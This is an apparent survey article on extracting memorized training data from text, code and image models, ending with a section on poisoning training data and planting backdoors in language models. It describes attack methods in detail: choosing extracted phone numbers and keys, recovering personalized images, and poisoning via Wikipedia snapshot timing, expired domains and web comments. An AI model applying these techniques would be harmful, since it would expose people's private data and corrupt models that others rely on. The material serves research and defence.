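Someone who owns a novel can check a chatbot's version against it, but an attacker looking for an unknown phone number has no original to compare with and must decide whether to believe the model's output. Membership inference, which estimates whether a text was in the training data, could help the attacker choose among several possible completions and decide whether to trust the chosen one.

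Al Sahili and colleagues tested both uses on the model with 1.3 billion weights. Membership inference barely helped in choosing an ending. Taking the most probable of 20 candidates gave the right ending for 50.8% of the passages, and the best of ten more elaborate scores raised this to 51.3%.

Scoring the endings helped more with rejecting wrong ones. The most effective score compared the probability of an ending with and without the opening that led to it. A threshold that let through 5% of the wrong endings also let through 40.9% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 passages, with roughly 508 correct endings and 492 wrong ones, an attacker would keep about 208 correct and 25 wrong. Nearly nine in ten of those would be right, compared with about half before, but the attacker would lose about 300 correct endings.

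Most of this benefit comes from having a threshold at all. An attacker who applies one to the plain probability instead of the special score keeps about 189 correct endings and the same 25 wrong ones. The researchers also set their thresholds using the right answers, which a real attacker would not have.

A different approach is to use membership inference while the model is still writing. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, start from the observation that a model often knows nearly all of a memorized passage but goes wrong at one or two tokens, where a more common word narrowly beats the right one. After one wrong word, the rest of the passage may be lost. At each step, their method therefore compares the target model with a much smaller reference model, which has presumably memorized less. It gives each possible token $v$ the score

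$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(v)}{0.75\,P_{\text{reference}}(v) + 0.25}$$

and picks the token with the highest score. Suppose the target model gives a common word a probability of 0.5 and the word from the training text 0.4, while the reference model gives them 0.6 and 0.02. The common word scores 0.71 and the training word 1.51, so the method picks the training word. The constant 0.25 keeps the score from exploding when the reference model considers a word almost impossible.

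Chen and Shokri applied this method to the last ten tokens of passages from the training data of Pythia 6.9B, an open model. On average across seven kinds of text, the model's top-ranked token was correct at all ten positions for 10.5% of the passages, and wrong at one or two positions for a further 18.7%. The new method recovered some of the passages in the second group. It requires the probabilities of the top 20 or so tokens, which many chatbots don't reveal.

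### Records from private conversations

Companies often train a general model further on their customers' conversations. In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied bots that book restaurants, hotels and taxis. During a conversation, such a bot keeps a structured record of what the customer wants, such as a restaurant's name, a time and the number of guests. The researchers tried to extract these records because the bot is trained to write them, while the customer's sentences serve only as context.

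Researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 8,438 public dialogues as a stand-in for private ones. The bot often produced an empty record when it had no conversation to work from, so they varied the sampling to get fuller records and ranked the output by probability. Ranking made more difference here than it did for targeted extraction. In one test, 14.4% of the generated records matched the training data, compared with 26% of the 100 top-ranked ones. For single values such as a name, the best precision was 67%.

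When the attacker already knew part of a record, precision rose to as much as 100% for single values and more than 70% for full records. Someone who knows where a person is staying might therefore learn the other details of the trip.

These percentages are the share of the attacker's results that appear somewhere in the training data, not the share of customers whose data leaked. A popular restaurant appears in many of the dialogues, so a correct restaurant name may reveal nothing about anyone. Zhang and colleagues also count a record as correct if it matches part of a longer one. Their results still show that a bot can reveal structured records of conversations even if it never repeats what a customer typed.

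### Language models that fill in blanks

The attacks so far work from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with masked positions and fills them in over several steps, in any order, so the number of steps affects how much it leaks. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, write the chance of recovering a masked text exactly as

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{N} \prod_{i \in \Delta_k} \Pr(z_i \mid \text{tokens visible before step } k)$$

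where $N$ is the number of steps, $\Delta_k$ is the set of positions filled at step $k$ and $z_i$ is the correct token at position $i$. The model fills in the tokens of a single step without seeing one another. Suppose an email address has two missing tokens, and the surrounding text gives each correct token a probability of 0.5. If the model fills in both at once, it gets the address right with probability 0.25. If it fills in one first, and this raises the probability of the other to 0.95, the chance is 0.475.

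Luo and colleagues prove that splitting the same sequence of tokens into finer steps never lowers the chance of exact recovery, provided that extra correct context never makes a correct token less likely. Their experimental results are consistent with this. They further trained LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, on the Enron emails and gave it the text before 3,000 email addresses. Within 10,000 attempts, the model had at least an even chance of producing each of 179 addresses when it filled in one token per step, compared with 9 addresses when it filled in everything at once.

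To compare diffusion and autoregressive models fairly, Luo and colleagues trained one of each from scratch on the same data, with 1.1 billion weights each. In the same test, the autoregressive model leaked 213 addresses and the diffusion model leaked 16. This suggests that diffusion models are safer, at least against an attacker who has only the text before the secret.

Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, object that this test gives the attacker too little text. An attacker may have the text on both sides of a missing passage, for example because a court has ordered the release of a document with the names and addresses blacked out, and a diffusion model can use both sides. Wang and Asokan further trained LLaDA-8B on Enron emails, masked only the email addresses and had the model fill them in. It recovered 40.5% of the addresses,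 compared with 16.3% when it saw only the text before each one. Before the extra training, it recovered only 1.4%, so it had learned nearly all the addresses it recovered from these emails.

An attacker can also use the later text with an autoregressive model, though less directly, by sampling several addresses, inserting each into the document and keeping the one that makes the whole text most probable. This way, Wang and Asokan recovered about 50% of the addresses from Llama 2 7B, an autoregressive model of similar size, compared with 35.9% when they used only the text before the address. They still recovered fewer from the diffusion model, but the gap was much smaller than in Luo and colleagues' test. All these models were trained on the emails for five passes, compared with one for Luo and colleagues' models, which may explain part of the higher rates.

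Diffusion models can also reconstruct a prompt from its response. Wang and Asokan trained two of them on 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses, then masked the prompts and had the models fill them in from the responses. One model recovered 3.4% of the prompts exactly and the other 1.8%. The prompts came from the training data, so the result matters for users whose chats a developer trains on, but it doesn't mean that anyone who sees a chatbot's answer can recover the question.

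### Is code easier to recover than prose?

Al-Kaswan and colleagues concluded that code models memorize their training data at a lower rate than models for prose. They had expected a higher rate, because code is full of fixed patterns. Their test for code was similar to the competition for prose. They took random 150-token stretches from Python files with at least five copies on GitHub, and kept 1,000 whose last 50 tokens a code model could produce from the first 100. They then gave various models only the middle 50 tokens. The code model CodeGen-Mono-16B completed 47% of the samples exactly.

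The results of Al Sahili and colleagues also suggest that code models leak less than other models, since a model with fewer than half as many weights completed 70.6% of the prose passages. But both tests consist of passages chosen because some model could already complete them, and each test used a different model to choose them. The models also learned from different data, and some developers never published theirs, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues had to presume that it included popular files. The 47% is therefore solid evidence that code models leak, but weaker evidence that they leak less than other models.

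Chen and Shokri avoided part of this problem by testing one model on both kinds of text, using passages not selected for being easy. Pythia 6.9B predicted each of the last ten tokens correctly in more than 40% of the GitHub samples, about four times the average of 10.5%. This seems to contradict Al-Kaswan and colleagues, but ten tokens of code may be little more than closing brackets and a return statement. Without a comparison with unseen code, there is no way to tell how much of the 40% is memorization.

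In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared the open model OLMo 3 32B with a copy saved before a late stage of its training. They took functions, which are named blocks of code that do one job, from the data for that stage. They gave both models the line that names each function and some of the code above it. On one set of Python functions, the finished model reproduced 1.6% almost word for word and the earlier copy reproduced 1.2%, so most of the apparent extraction would have happened without this stage of training.

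Across several models and programming languages, 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions passed the stricter test, in which only the finished model succeeded. Cooper and colleagues could extract 1.42% of Wikipedia passages word for word from the previous model, OLMo 2 32B, but they used a more lenient test, which counted a passage if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it. Some of the code had also appeared earlier in OLMo 3's training, so the code test measures only the extra memorization from the last stage. Still, the results give no reason to think that code itself is much safer or much more exposed than prose.

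The type of code seems to matter more. Al-Kaswan and colleagues sorted the samples by content and found that models memorized "data carriers," such as dictionaries, at a higher rate than ordinary code, tests or documentation. A dictionary here is a list that pairs names with values, such as countries with their telephone codes. The values are often arbitrary, so a model that reproduces them has probably memorized them. Different models also memorized different samples, so an attacker with access to several could extract more than from any one alone.

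### Passwords and keys in code

Programmers sometimes write a password or an API key (a string that lets a program use an online service) directly into their code. If they publish the file, a crawler may collect the secret with the rest of the file. Meeus and colleagues cite studies by Niu and colleagues (2023), Huang and colleagues (2024) and Nie and colleagues (2025) on extracting keys and personal information from code models. Earlier research on code also used the two general approaches. Yang and colleagues (2024) let models write from an empty prompt and searched the training data for matches, while others supplied known openings.

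A random key of 20 letters and digits has about $7 \times 10^{35}$ possible values, so a model that outputs a genuine one has not produced it by chance. Unlike with other code, an attacker can check an extracted credential without membership inference, by trying it on the service that issued it. Even a method that is wrong 99 times out of 100 can be useful to an attacker who can test every result automatically, as long as the service doesn't block repeated attempts.

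However, the leak may not be new. If the key was in a public file, other people could have found it long before any developer trained a model on it, and a careful owner will have replaced it by then. A model adds to the danger when the owner deleted the file but forgot to change the key, or when the code was never public. The second case may become more common, since Meeus and colleagues note that model developers increasingly train on users' coding sessions.

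### The same logic in different words

A search for copied text can miss copied code, because a model can rename variables and rearrange steps without changing what a function does. Meeus and colleagues use the term "functional memorization" for cases where a model reproduces the behavior of a function from its training data but not its wording.

Their definition has three conditions. The model's version must behave like the original, its text must not be too similar, and a reference model that has not trained on the function must fail to produce an equivalent. To compare behavior, a coding agent builds an environment in which both versions can run and tries them on about ten different inputs:

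$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{inputs on which both versions do the same}}{\text{inputs tried}}$$

The comparison between two functions covers their returned values, error messages, changes to files and calls to other programs. The researchers required a similarity of at least 0.8. They also required the inputs to run at least 80% of the original function's lines and to produce at least two different results, since otherwise two functions that always return zero would pass.

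In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. Given only the function's first line, OLMo 3 32B wrote a version with a completely different structure that behaved the same way on 80% of the inputs. An earlier copy of the model, from before the last stage of training, wrote something unrelated that didn't match the original's behavior on any input.

For OLMo 3 32B, between 1.0% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the programming language and the dataset. Rust and C had the highest rates, and the rates for Java and Go were about half as high. Two older code models reached only 0.3% to 0.5%, perhaps because they write fewer working functions. The researchers had kept only functions with logic an owner might want to protect, so these are not rates for code in general.

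Searches for copied text and tests of behavior found mostly different cases. Of the functions that the behavior test flagged for OLMo 3 32B, 92.2% shared too little text with the original for a text search to find them. Of the functions that a text search flagged, 66.9% did not behave like the original, because they shared its comments or standard phrases but not its logic.

Some of this may not be memorization. The finished model had trained on much more code since the earlier copy, so it may simply have become a better programmer. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the prompt did not describe what the function should do. They also found that the functions reproduced in this way had an average of 83 close equivalents in the Python training data, compared with 14 for functions that the model did not reproduce. The model may therefore have learned common solutions rather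 than one company's secrets. The examples with arbitrary values are stronger evidence of memorization, because general programming skill is not enough to deduce a particular company's figures for a list of cities.

### What leaks and how soon it does harm

The percentages in these studies can't be used to rank what leaks most, because the studies measured different things. Some researchers tested passages they knew were memorized, others took random functions, and others planted phone numbers in a small dataset. Leak rates differ most between pretraining and further training on a small dataset. A model may reveal a third or more of the phone numbers it saw once in a set of fewer than 20,000 emails, while only about one in a hundred random passages from a huge pretraining dataset comes out word for word. Customer records that a company uses to train its own model are therefore at greater risk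 than a name that appears on one web page among billions.

Copied prose and licensed code usually do harm slowly. A publisher may lose sales or spend years in court. With code, the risk can fall on an innocent user. Much open-source code has a license that lets others reuse it only if they publish their own code on the same terms. A programmer who accepts a memorized function from an assistant may break the license without ever seeing it. If the function has the same logic but is written differently, the owner may never notice the copying, and it is less certain that the license applies.

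Names, addresses and phone numbers can do harm once somebody decides to use them, for instance to harass a person or make a fraudulent call more believable. A program can try a live password or key within seconds of the model's answer, without anyone having to plan how to use it. If it opens a company's database, the first leak can lead directly to a much larger one. The owner can stop this by changing the password or key, but a home address is much harder to change, and a company can't make a leaked trading algorithm secret again.

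## Recovering training images from image generators

Many image generators accept only a written description, so an attacker who wants to recover a training image has to find or guess its caption, generate many pictures and work out which are copies. With a text model, the attacker can supply the start of a training passage and let the model finish it.

### The attack on Stable Diffusion

Nasr and colleagues tried to recover training images from a version of Stable Diffusion with 890 million weights, trained on 160 million captioned images. They expected the model to have memorized mainly images that appeared many times in its training data, so they first looked for duplicates. They used CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers that are similar for similar content, because comparing every pair of images pixel by pixel would have taken too much computation. They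 then picked the 350,000 most-duplicated images and generated 500 pictures from each one's caption, or 175 million in all.

Next they had to find likely copies using only the generated pictures. A diffusion model starts each picture from fresh random noise, so a caption about a dog on a beach will normally produce a different dog, pose and sky each time. If many different noise samples lead to the same picture, the noise has had almost no influence on it. A short caption can't specify every detail of a photograph either, so the details must come from the model's weights.

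The researchers flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 pictures were nearly identical to one another. Two matching pictures would have been weak evidence, because 500 pictures form 124,750 pairs and some would look alike by chance. Unrelated pictures with plain gray backgrounds also tended to match. To prevent this, they cut each picture into 16 tiles and judged each pair of pictures by the tiles that differed most.

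They then compared the flagged pictures with the training images, and 94 were copies by their distance criterion. They found another 13 near-copies by eye, which should bring the total to 107, but they report 109. Later papers cite various counts. For example, Kowalczuk and colleagues give 50, the number the attack could identify with no false positives.

Even the highest count is only about three in 10,000 of the images tried, which the researchers had chosen because they were likely to be memorized. Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-copies in the training data. A recognizable person appeared in 58% of the recovered images, and most of the others showed products, logos or posters.

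The same team also tested Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion weights that was not open to the public. It reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated images, a far higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, but the top 1,000 should be easier targets than the top 350,000 used for Stable Diffusion. The researchers then tried images that appeared only once and looked unlike the rest of the training data. Imagen reproduced three of 500, and Stable Diffusion none of 10,000. Repetition therefore makes copying more likely, but a model can also copy an image that appears only once.

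In a separate experiment, Nasr and colleagues trained 16 small diffusion models, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 collection of tiny pictures. They generated about a million pictures without prompts and found copies of 1,280 different training images, about 2.5% of the collection. They found the copies by searching the training data directly, so the experiment measures what the models had memorized, not what an outsider could steal. A single model would also have yielded fewer copies than the 16 combined.

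Generating pictures and sorting them afterwards wastes most of the computation. In *MGE*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) steer the model toward its training data while it is still removing noise. At some steps, they calculate a membership inference score for the unfinished picture and adjust the picture to improve that score. At first this often produced pictures with poor detail that scored well but weren't copies. Averaging the score over recolored, resized, shifted and partly blanked versions of each picture raised the number of CIFAR-10 images recovered from 18 to 141. Ordinary generation recovered 55 from the same number of pictures. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, steering recovered 27 images and ordinary generation 7, out of 250,000 pictures each. Even with steering, only about one picture in 9,000 was a new copy, and the method needs access to the model's internal calculations.

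### Copied layouts

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found a faster way to detect memorized images. After one noise-removal step, most images are still blurry, but memorized ones already have sharp edges. Checking for those edges takes four runs of the network per caption, compared with at least 8,000 to generate 500 finished images.

This search also turned up copies that matched no single training image. An online shop may photograph a furnished room once, then digitally change the carpet's color for each product. A model trained on these pictures can reproduce the room almost exactly and vary only the carpet. Webster calls such copies "template verbatims." He confirmed them by searching the training data for the closest images and ignoring the part that varied. Comparing whole images can miss this kind of copying, much as a text search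 can miss a copied function with renamed variables.

Webster then tried captions that worked on the first version of Stable Diffusion on other models:

| Model | Near-duplicates removed before training? | Copies of the image that belongs to the caption | Copies of a different training image | Copied templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion v1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
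| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |

These counts come from Webster's table, which lists four exact copies from Stable Diffusion v2, although his text says he found none. With either figure, removing near-duplicates seems to have worked much better against exact copies than against templates. Pictures of the same room with different carpets may not count as duplicates, so they can all stay in the training data, and the model trains on the room repeatedly. The counts can't be used to rank the models, because Webster did not run a full search on each. He tested Midjourney, a commercial generator, by hand on only about 100 captions.

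All these attacks relied on captions from the training data. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, tested whether ordinary users could produce copies by accident. They added a color or style to each of 108 generic product names, mostly from shopping sites, and used these prompts to generate 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion v1.4. Forty-three of the names produced at least one copied template, and the researchers identified 67 templates in all. In a survey, 70 volunteers generally agreed with their judgments about what was copied.

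Some of the pictures showed real people who had modeled clothes for a shop, although the prompt named only a garment. A user would have no reason to suspect that the face was a real person's. Other pictures combined several sources, such as a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another, which makes it harder to tell whose pictures the model copied.

Yarkoni and colleagues also searched two large collections of real prompts for the same product names. They ran 35 of the shortest matches, and 15 produced a copied template. That rate can't be applied to ordinary requests, because only about 0.2% of the Midjourney prompts and 0.05% of the Stable Diffusion prompts contained one of the names.

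### Completing a partial picture

Autoregressive image models are open to an attack much closer to the one on language models. They predict each token of an image from the ones before it, so an attacker can use the first tokens as a prefix, just like the first words of a passage. Kowalczuk and colleagues noticed that many of the images they recovered had unusual backgrounds. They reason that a piece of such a background may point to one training image, whereas plain grass would fit thousands of photographs of dogs.

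The researchers attacked three models trained on ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. They first ran the training images through each model and measured how well it predicted their tokens. This takes one pass per image, because the model can predict every token at once when given the real image. They kept the five best-predicted images in each class, gave the model the first tokens of each, and had it generate the rest. They counted a result as a copy if it scored at least 0.75 on SSCD, a measure of image copying on which identical images score 1.

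Researchers generated 5,000 images per model and recovered 698 training images from VAR-d30, 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H. The method produced no copies of images that the models had not trained on. None of the 698 matched its original token for token, because slightly different tokens can decode into nearly the same picture. The exact-match test often used for text would therefore have found no memorization.

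The two attacks start from different knowledge, so the contrast between 5,000 generations and 175 million doesn't show that autoregressive models are vastly easier to attack than diffusion models. Nasr and colleagues needed captions, while Kowalczuk and colleagues needed the training images themselves, both to choose the candidates and to supply the prefixes. The second result is strong evidence of memorization but weaker evidence of what an outsider could recover. A realistic attacker might have a cropped copy of a photograph and want the missing part.

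Kowalczuk and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that nobody had shown memorization in large diffusion models other than the one in the 175-million-picture attack. Nasr and colleagues had recovered images from Imagen in the paper that reported that attack, and Webster had found copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion v2, DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney v4.

Diffusion models can also work from part of a picture. Nasr and colleagues tested attacks in which small diffusion models filled in a missing part of a training image. An attacker can use inputs other than prompts if the interface accepts them.

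Membership inference gives a better comparison between the two designs, because Kowalczuk and colleagues ran it on both with the same training images. The table shows the share of training images each attack detected while wrongly flagging 1% of other images, so random guessing would score 1%. SiT-XL/2 was the most exposed of the diffusion models.

| Model | Type | Weights | Best attack for that type | Same simple attack on all models |
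| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAR-d30 | Autoregressive | 2.1 billion | 94.57% | 4.95% |
| RAR-XXL | Autoregressive | 1.5 billion | 49.80% | 5.73% |
| MAR-H | Autoregressive, with a diffusion component | 0.94 billion | 3.40% | 1.61% |
| SiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 0.68 billion | 6.38% | 0.95% |

The gap between autoregressive and diffusion models looks very large under the best attacks, but the researchers designed some of those attacks specifically for autoregressive models. The simple attack still detected more images in the autoregressive models, though only about 5% in the largest ones. Size also explains part of the difference. VAR-d30 has about twice as many weights as the largest diffusion model in the study, and the best attack detected only 9.26% of images in a VAR model with 600 million weights. For VAR and RAR models with around 1 billion weights, the rate reached about 25%, far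 above that of any diffusion model.

Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest three reasons why a model's design itself might affect how much it leaks. A model like VAR or RAR outputs a probability for every token, which gives an attacker more information than a diffusion model's noise estimate. It also learns more from each pass over a training image. RAR makes 256 predictions per image, while a diffusion model is trained on one noisy version. Finally, each token's probability gives slightly different information about the model, so combining them helps an attacker a lot, whereas a diffusion model's estimates at different steps are largely redundant. MAR-H, which does not output token probabilities, leaked much less, as the first reason would predict.

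The evidence suggests that diffusion models are more private than autoregressive models, at least among large models trained on ImageNet. It is unclear whether this holds for commercial generators. The researchers could not properly test the largest autoregressive models because the developers had not fully disclosed the training data.

### Why diffusion models memorize

Duplication is the oldest explanation for why image generators copy training images, and it has strong support. It can't be the only cause, however, because Stable Diffusion failed to reproduce nearly all of the 350,000 most-duplicated images. Webster found that the images it did copy were more likely to have appeared repeatedly with the same caption. When a caption always accompanies one picture, the model learns to produce exactly that picture from it, and this fixed link is missing when the picture has many different captions.

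According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026), Somepalli and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's use of text affected copying about as much as duplication did, and that copying was much rarer in models that take no prompt.

Sharma and Martiniani recovered images from Stable Diffusion v1.4 without any prompt. They added noise to a picture, had the model remove the noise, and repeated this thousands of times. Most pictures kept changing, but some became stable. In one run, the picture turned into a room with a yellow chair and stayed that way for more than 2,000 cycles. A reverse image search found near-duplicates on the web, apparently from shops that place different artworks in the same room. The model can therefore reproduce a memorized picture without its caption. Captions may still play a role in memorization, because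 Stable Diffusion was trained with them.

*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) traces much of the copying to how the model receives its prompt. Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses CLIP to turn every prompt into 77 vectors, or embeddings. CLIP's training optimized only the vector for the end-of-text marker, which came to summarize the whole caption. When a prompt is short, version 1.4 fills the unused positions with more copies of that marker. All the memorized prompts in earlier studies had fewer than 40 tokens, so the image generator received more than 30 near-copies of the same summary.

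Kim and No tested 458 captions that reliably produced copies of training images. When they removed only the vectors for the words, the output still looked much like the original copy, with an average SSCD similarity score of 0.42. When they kept those vectors and removed the end marker and its repeats, the score fell to 0.04 and the image became incoherent.

They also report that exact copying largely disappears in Stable Diffusion v2.1, which no longer repeats the end marker. But the developers of version 2 had also removed near-duplicates from its training data, and Webster credits that change for the drop. Comparing the versions can't separate the two causes. The tests on version 1.4 avoid this problem because they change only the input. However, they show what makes the model reproduce a picture, not why it memorized the picture.

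Guidance, the step that exaggerates the difference between the model's estimates with and without the prompt, can strengthen the pull toward a memorized picture. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, analyze the process mathematically. They prove that if the model's training error on an image and its caption is low enough, the estimate made with the caption will probably be close to that image at the very first step, when the input is still pure noise. This fits the sharp edges that Webster saw. The estimate made without the caption is close to the average of all training images at that point. The guided estimate of the finished picture is then roughly

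$$\mu + g\,(x^* - \mu)$$

where $x^*$ is the training image, $\mu$ is the average and $g$ is the strength of the guidance. Suppose one value is 0.5 in the average and 0.6 in the training image, and $g$ is 5. The guided estimate is 1.0, far beyond the correct value. This overshoot moves the unfinished picture toward the training image, and because both estimates use that picture as input, the one made without the caption can start to shift as well. If both eventually reach 0.6, guidance has no difference left to exaggerate, and the model outputs 0.6.

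The proof assumes that the model makes the best possible estimates, which real models only approximate. It also assumes that the model has a low error on one image and its caption, so it doesn't explain why a model learns some pairs so well.

Researchers disagree about which images those are. Some think models memorize outliers first, because unusual examples cause the largest errors late in training. The three unique images from Imagen seem to support this, but Nasr and colleagues looked for unique images only among outliers. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues found the opposite in a controlled experiment, described in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026). They trained diffusion models on 20,000 artificial strings of 16 symbols, built from parts that varied in how common they were. The models began to copy strings made of common parts first, even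 when no string appeared twice. They report the same pattern in models trained on images.

This could help explain the shop templates, where most of the picture is repeated across images. It fits less well with the unusual backgrounds that Kowalczuk and colleagues noticed, though those came from autoregressive models and from an attack that supplied part of the background. If Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues are right, removing duplicate images will not be enough to prevent memorization, because parts repeated across different images will remain.

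### Personalized models

Many people train an existing diffusion model further on a handful of pictures, for example to reproduce a face or a drawing style, and then share the resulting model on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2025) shows that an attacker can often recover some of those pictures from the shared model.

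The attacker downloads both the personalized model and the original it was based on, and compares their noise estimates at each step. The difference shows how the additional pictures changed the model. The attacker exaggerates that change:

$$\epsilon_{\text{attack}} = \epsilon_{\text{new}} + (w-1)(\epsilon_{\text{new}} - \epsilon_{\text{old}})$$

If $w$ is 3 and the original model estimates 0.2 for some value while the personalized model estimates 0.3, the attacker uses 0.5. This steers generation away from what the original model would produce and toward the new pictures. The attacker generates many images this way, groups similar ones and keeps the most central image from each group.

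Wu and colleagues tested the method on models personalized with ten pictures by each of 20 artists and with pictures of 30 objects, and on models shared online. In most cases they recovered about 20% of the pictures. The main version of the attack assumes the attacker knows the captions used in the additional training. People sometimes publish these with the model, and the researchers could partly reconstruct missing captions from the changes in the weights.

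At that rate, someone who personalized a model with ten photographs of a child would expose about two of them. As with language models, examples in a small dataset used for further training are at much greater risk than those in a huge pretraining dataset. The risk to pictures is greatest when the owner publishes the model's weights, because this attack needs them.

### Newer generators

Researchers have published very little about extraction from the newest commercial image generators. Mei and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still used Stable Diffusion v1.5 as their largest target. Kim and No note that nobody has systematically examined the newer Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX model families for memorization.

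Yarkoni and colleagues offer some of the few results on newer models. They took product names that had led Stable Diffusion v1.4 to copy training images and tried them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney v6.1. All three produced some recognizable copies, but fewer than the older models, and Midjourney's were usually altered. In one case, Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced a known template but still showed a person in the same pose. The researchers give examples but no rates, and they did not search the newer models for templates that v1.4 had never copied.

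Closed commercial products are also harder to test. Companies rarely disclose their training images, so researchers can't count duplicates or check a suspected copy against the originals. Yarkoni and colleagues had to search the web for sources, which can confirm a copy but can't show that a picture is original. They also had to enter prompts into Midjourney through a chat interface, with little control over the random starting noise. Repeating the Stable Diffusion attack on such a product would mean requesting 175 million pictures from a company that could notice and stop it. The companies have the training data and could run such tests far more easily.

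## Poisoned training data and backdoors in language models that write text and code

Extraction takes information out of a trained model, whereas poisoning plants material in the training data that alters the model when the developer trains on it.

A backdoor, a planted behavior that waits for its trigger, has to meet two conditions. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) express them in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoored coding agents, roughly as

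$$f_{\text{backdoored}}(x) \approx f_{\text{original}}(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_{\text{backdoored}}(\tau(x)) = \pi(y)$$

where $x$ is an ordinary input, $y$ is the normal answer to it, $\tau(x)$ is the same input with the trigger added and $\pi(y)$ is the answer the attacker wants. The first condition keeps the backdoor hidden, because a model that meets it does as well on ordinary tests as the original. The attack success rate measures how often the second condition holds.

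Poisoning doesn't always create a backdoor. Someone who fills the web with a false claim about a vaccine is poisoning future models, but there is no trigger, and anyone who asks about the vaccine may get the claim. An attacker who has a model's weights can also create a backdoor without poisoned data, by editing the weights directly.

Web data also contains many honest mistakes. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that large models tolerate a lot of random noise, while tiny amounts of hostile data can cause specific errors. If a thousand careless pages misstate the year of a battle, they will probably give many different years, and the right one will still stand out. One person writing a thousand pages can repeat the same wrong year in all of them, so the errors reinforce each other.

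Training data can also repeat the same error by accident. Old programming tutorials recommend encryption methods that are no longer secure, and a code model trained on them may do the same. Ji and colleagues treated this as a separate risk from attacks on the model. The user gets bad code either way, but an attacker can choose the flaw and the victim, and can use a trigger so that the flaw doesn't appear in ordinary tests.

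### How hostile material gets in

Wikipedia is a common source of training data, and anyone can edit it. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time has little chance of reaching a model. But developers train on periodic copies of Wikipedia, not on the live site. When Carlini and colleagues examined the process, Wikipedia was copying its English articles twice a month, in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so an attacker could predict to the minute when it would copy a given article. An edit made just before that moment stays in the copy even if a volunteer reverts it soon afterwards.

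An attacker can take over web addresses listed in a dataset by buying domains that have expired. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 of its about 408 million captioned images. The buyer can replace the images but not the captions, which are part of the published list. The researchers bought six domains for each of ten datasets, left them empty, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out this attack. The only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

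Comment sections let an attacker put text on pages that belong to other people. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of web pages and ran the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3. Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. The planted text survived conversion to plain text in 71.9% of those cases, and 5.5% of the converted pages then passed every filter:

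$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of success, which is small but roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data (0.067%). Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. Most of those pages have no comment section. If the attacker targeted only pages that do, about one planted comment in 25 would survive, so they would have to post about 6,300.

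Poisoning training data this way would probably be harder in practice. Many sites require an account or have moderators who delete spam, and the researchers posted only to their own test sites. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, much shorter than the documents in the experiment that produced the figure of 250. Advertisements did not work because the version of a page that Common Crawl saves does not include the ad's content.

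Contractors who supply examples for post-training could tamper with them too. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues note that researchers know less about how practical this would be.

A supplier can also hand over a model that is already compromised. In their survey of attacks on generative AI, Zhang and colleagues distinguish between malicious code in a model file and a backdoor in the model's weights. Files in the pickle format can contain program code that runs when someone loads them. A newer format, SafeTensors, addresses this problem but can't prevent a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to a conditional instruction that the model has learned. The backdoor does no harm when someone opens the file,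 and the model behaves normally under almost all conditions.

### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data. For example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data in a 2024 study. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, which is a lot of text to add without the developer noticing.

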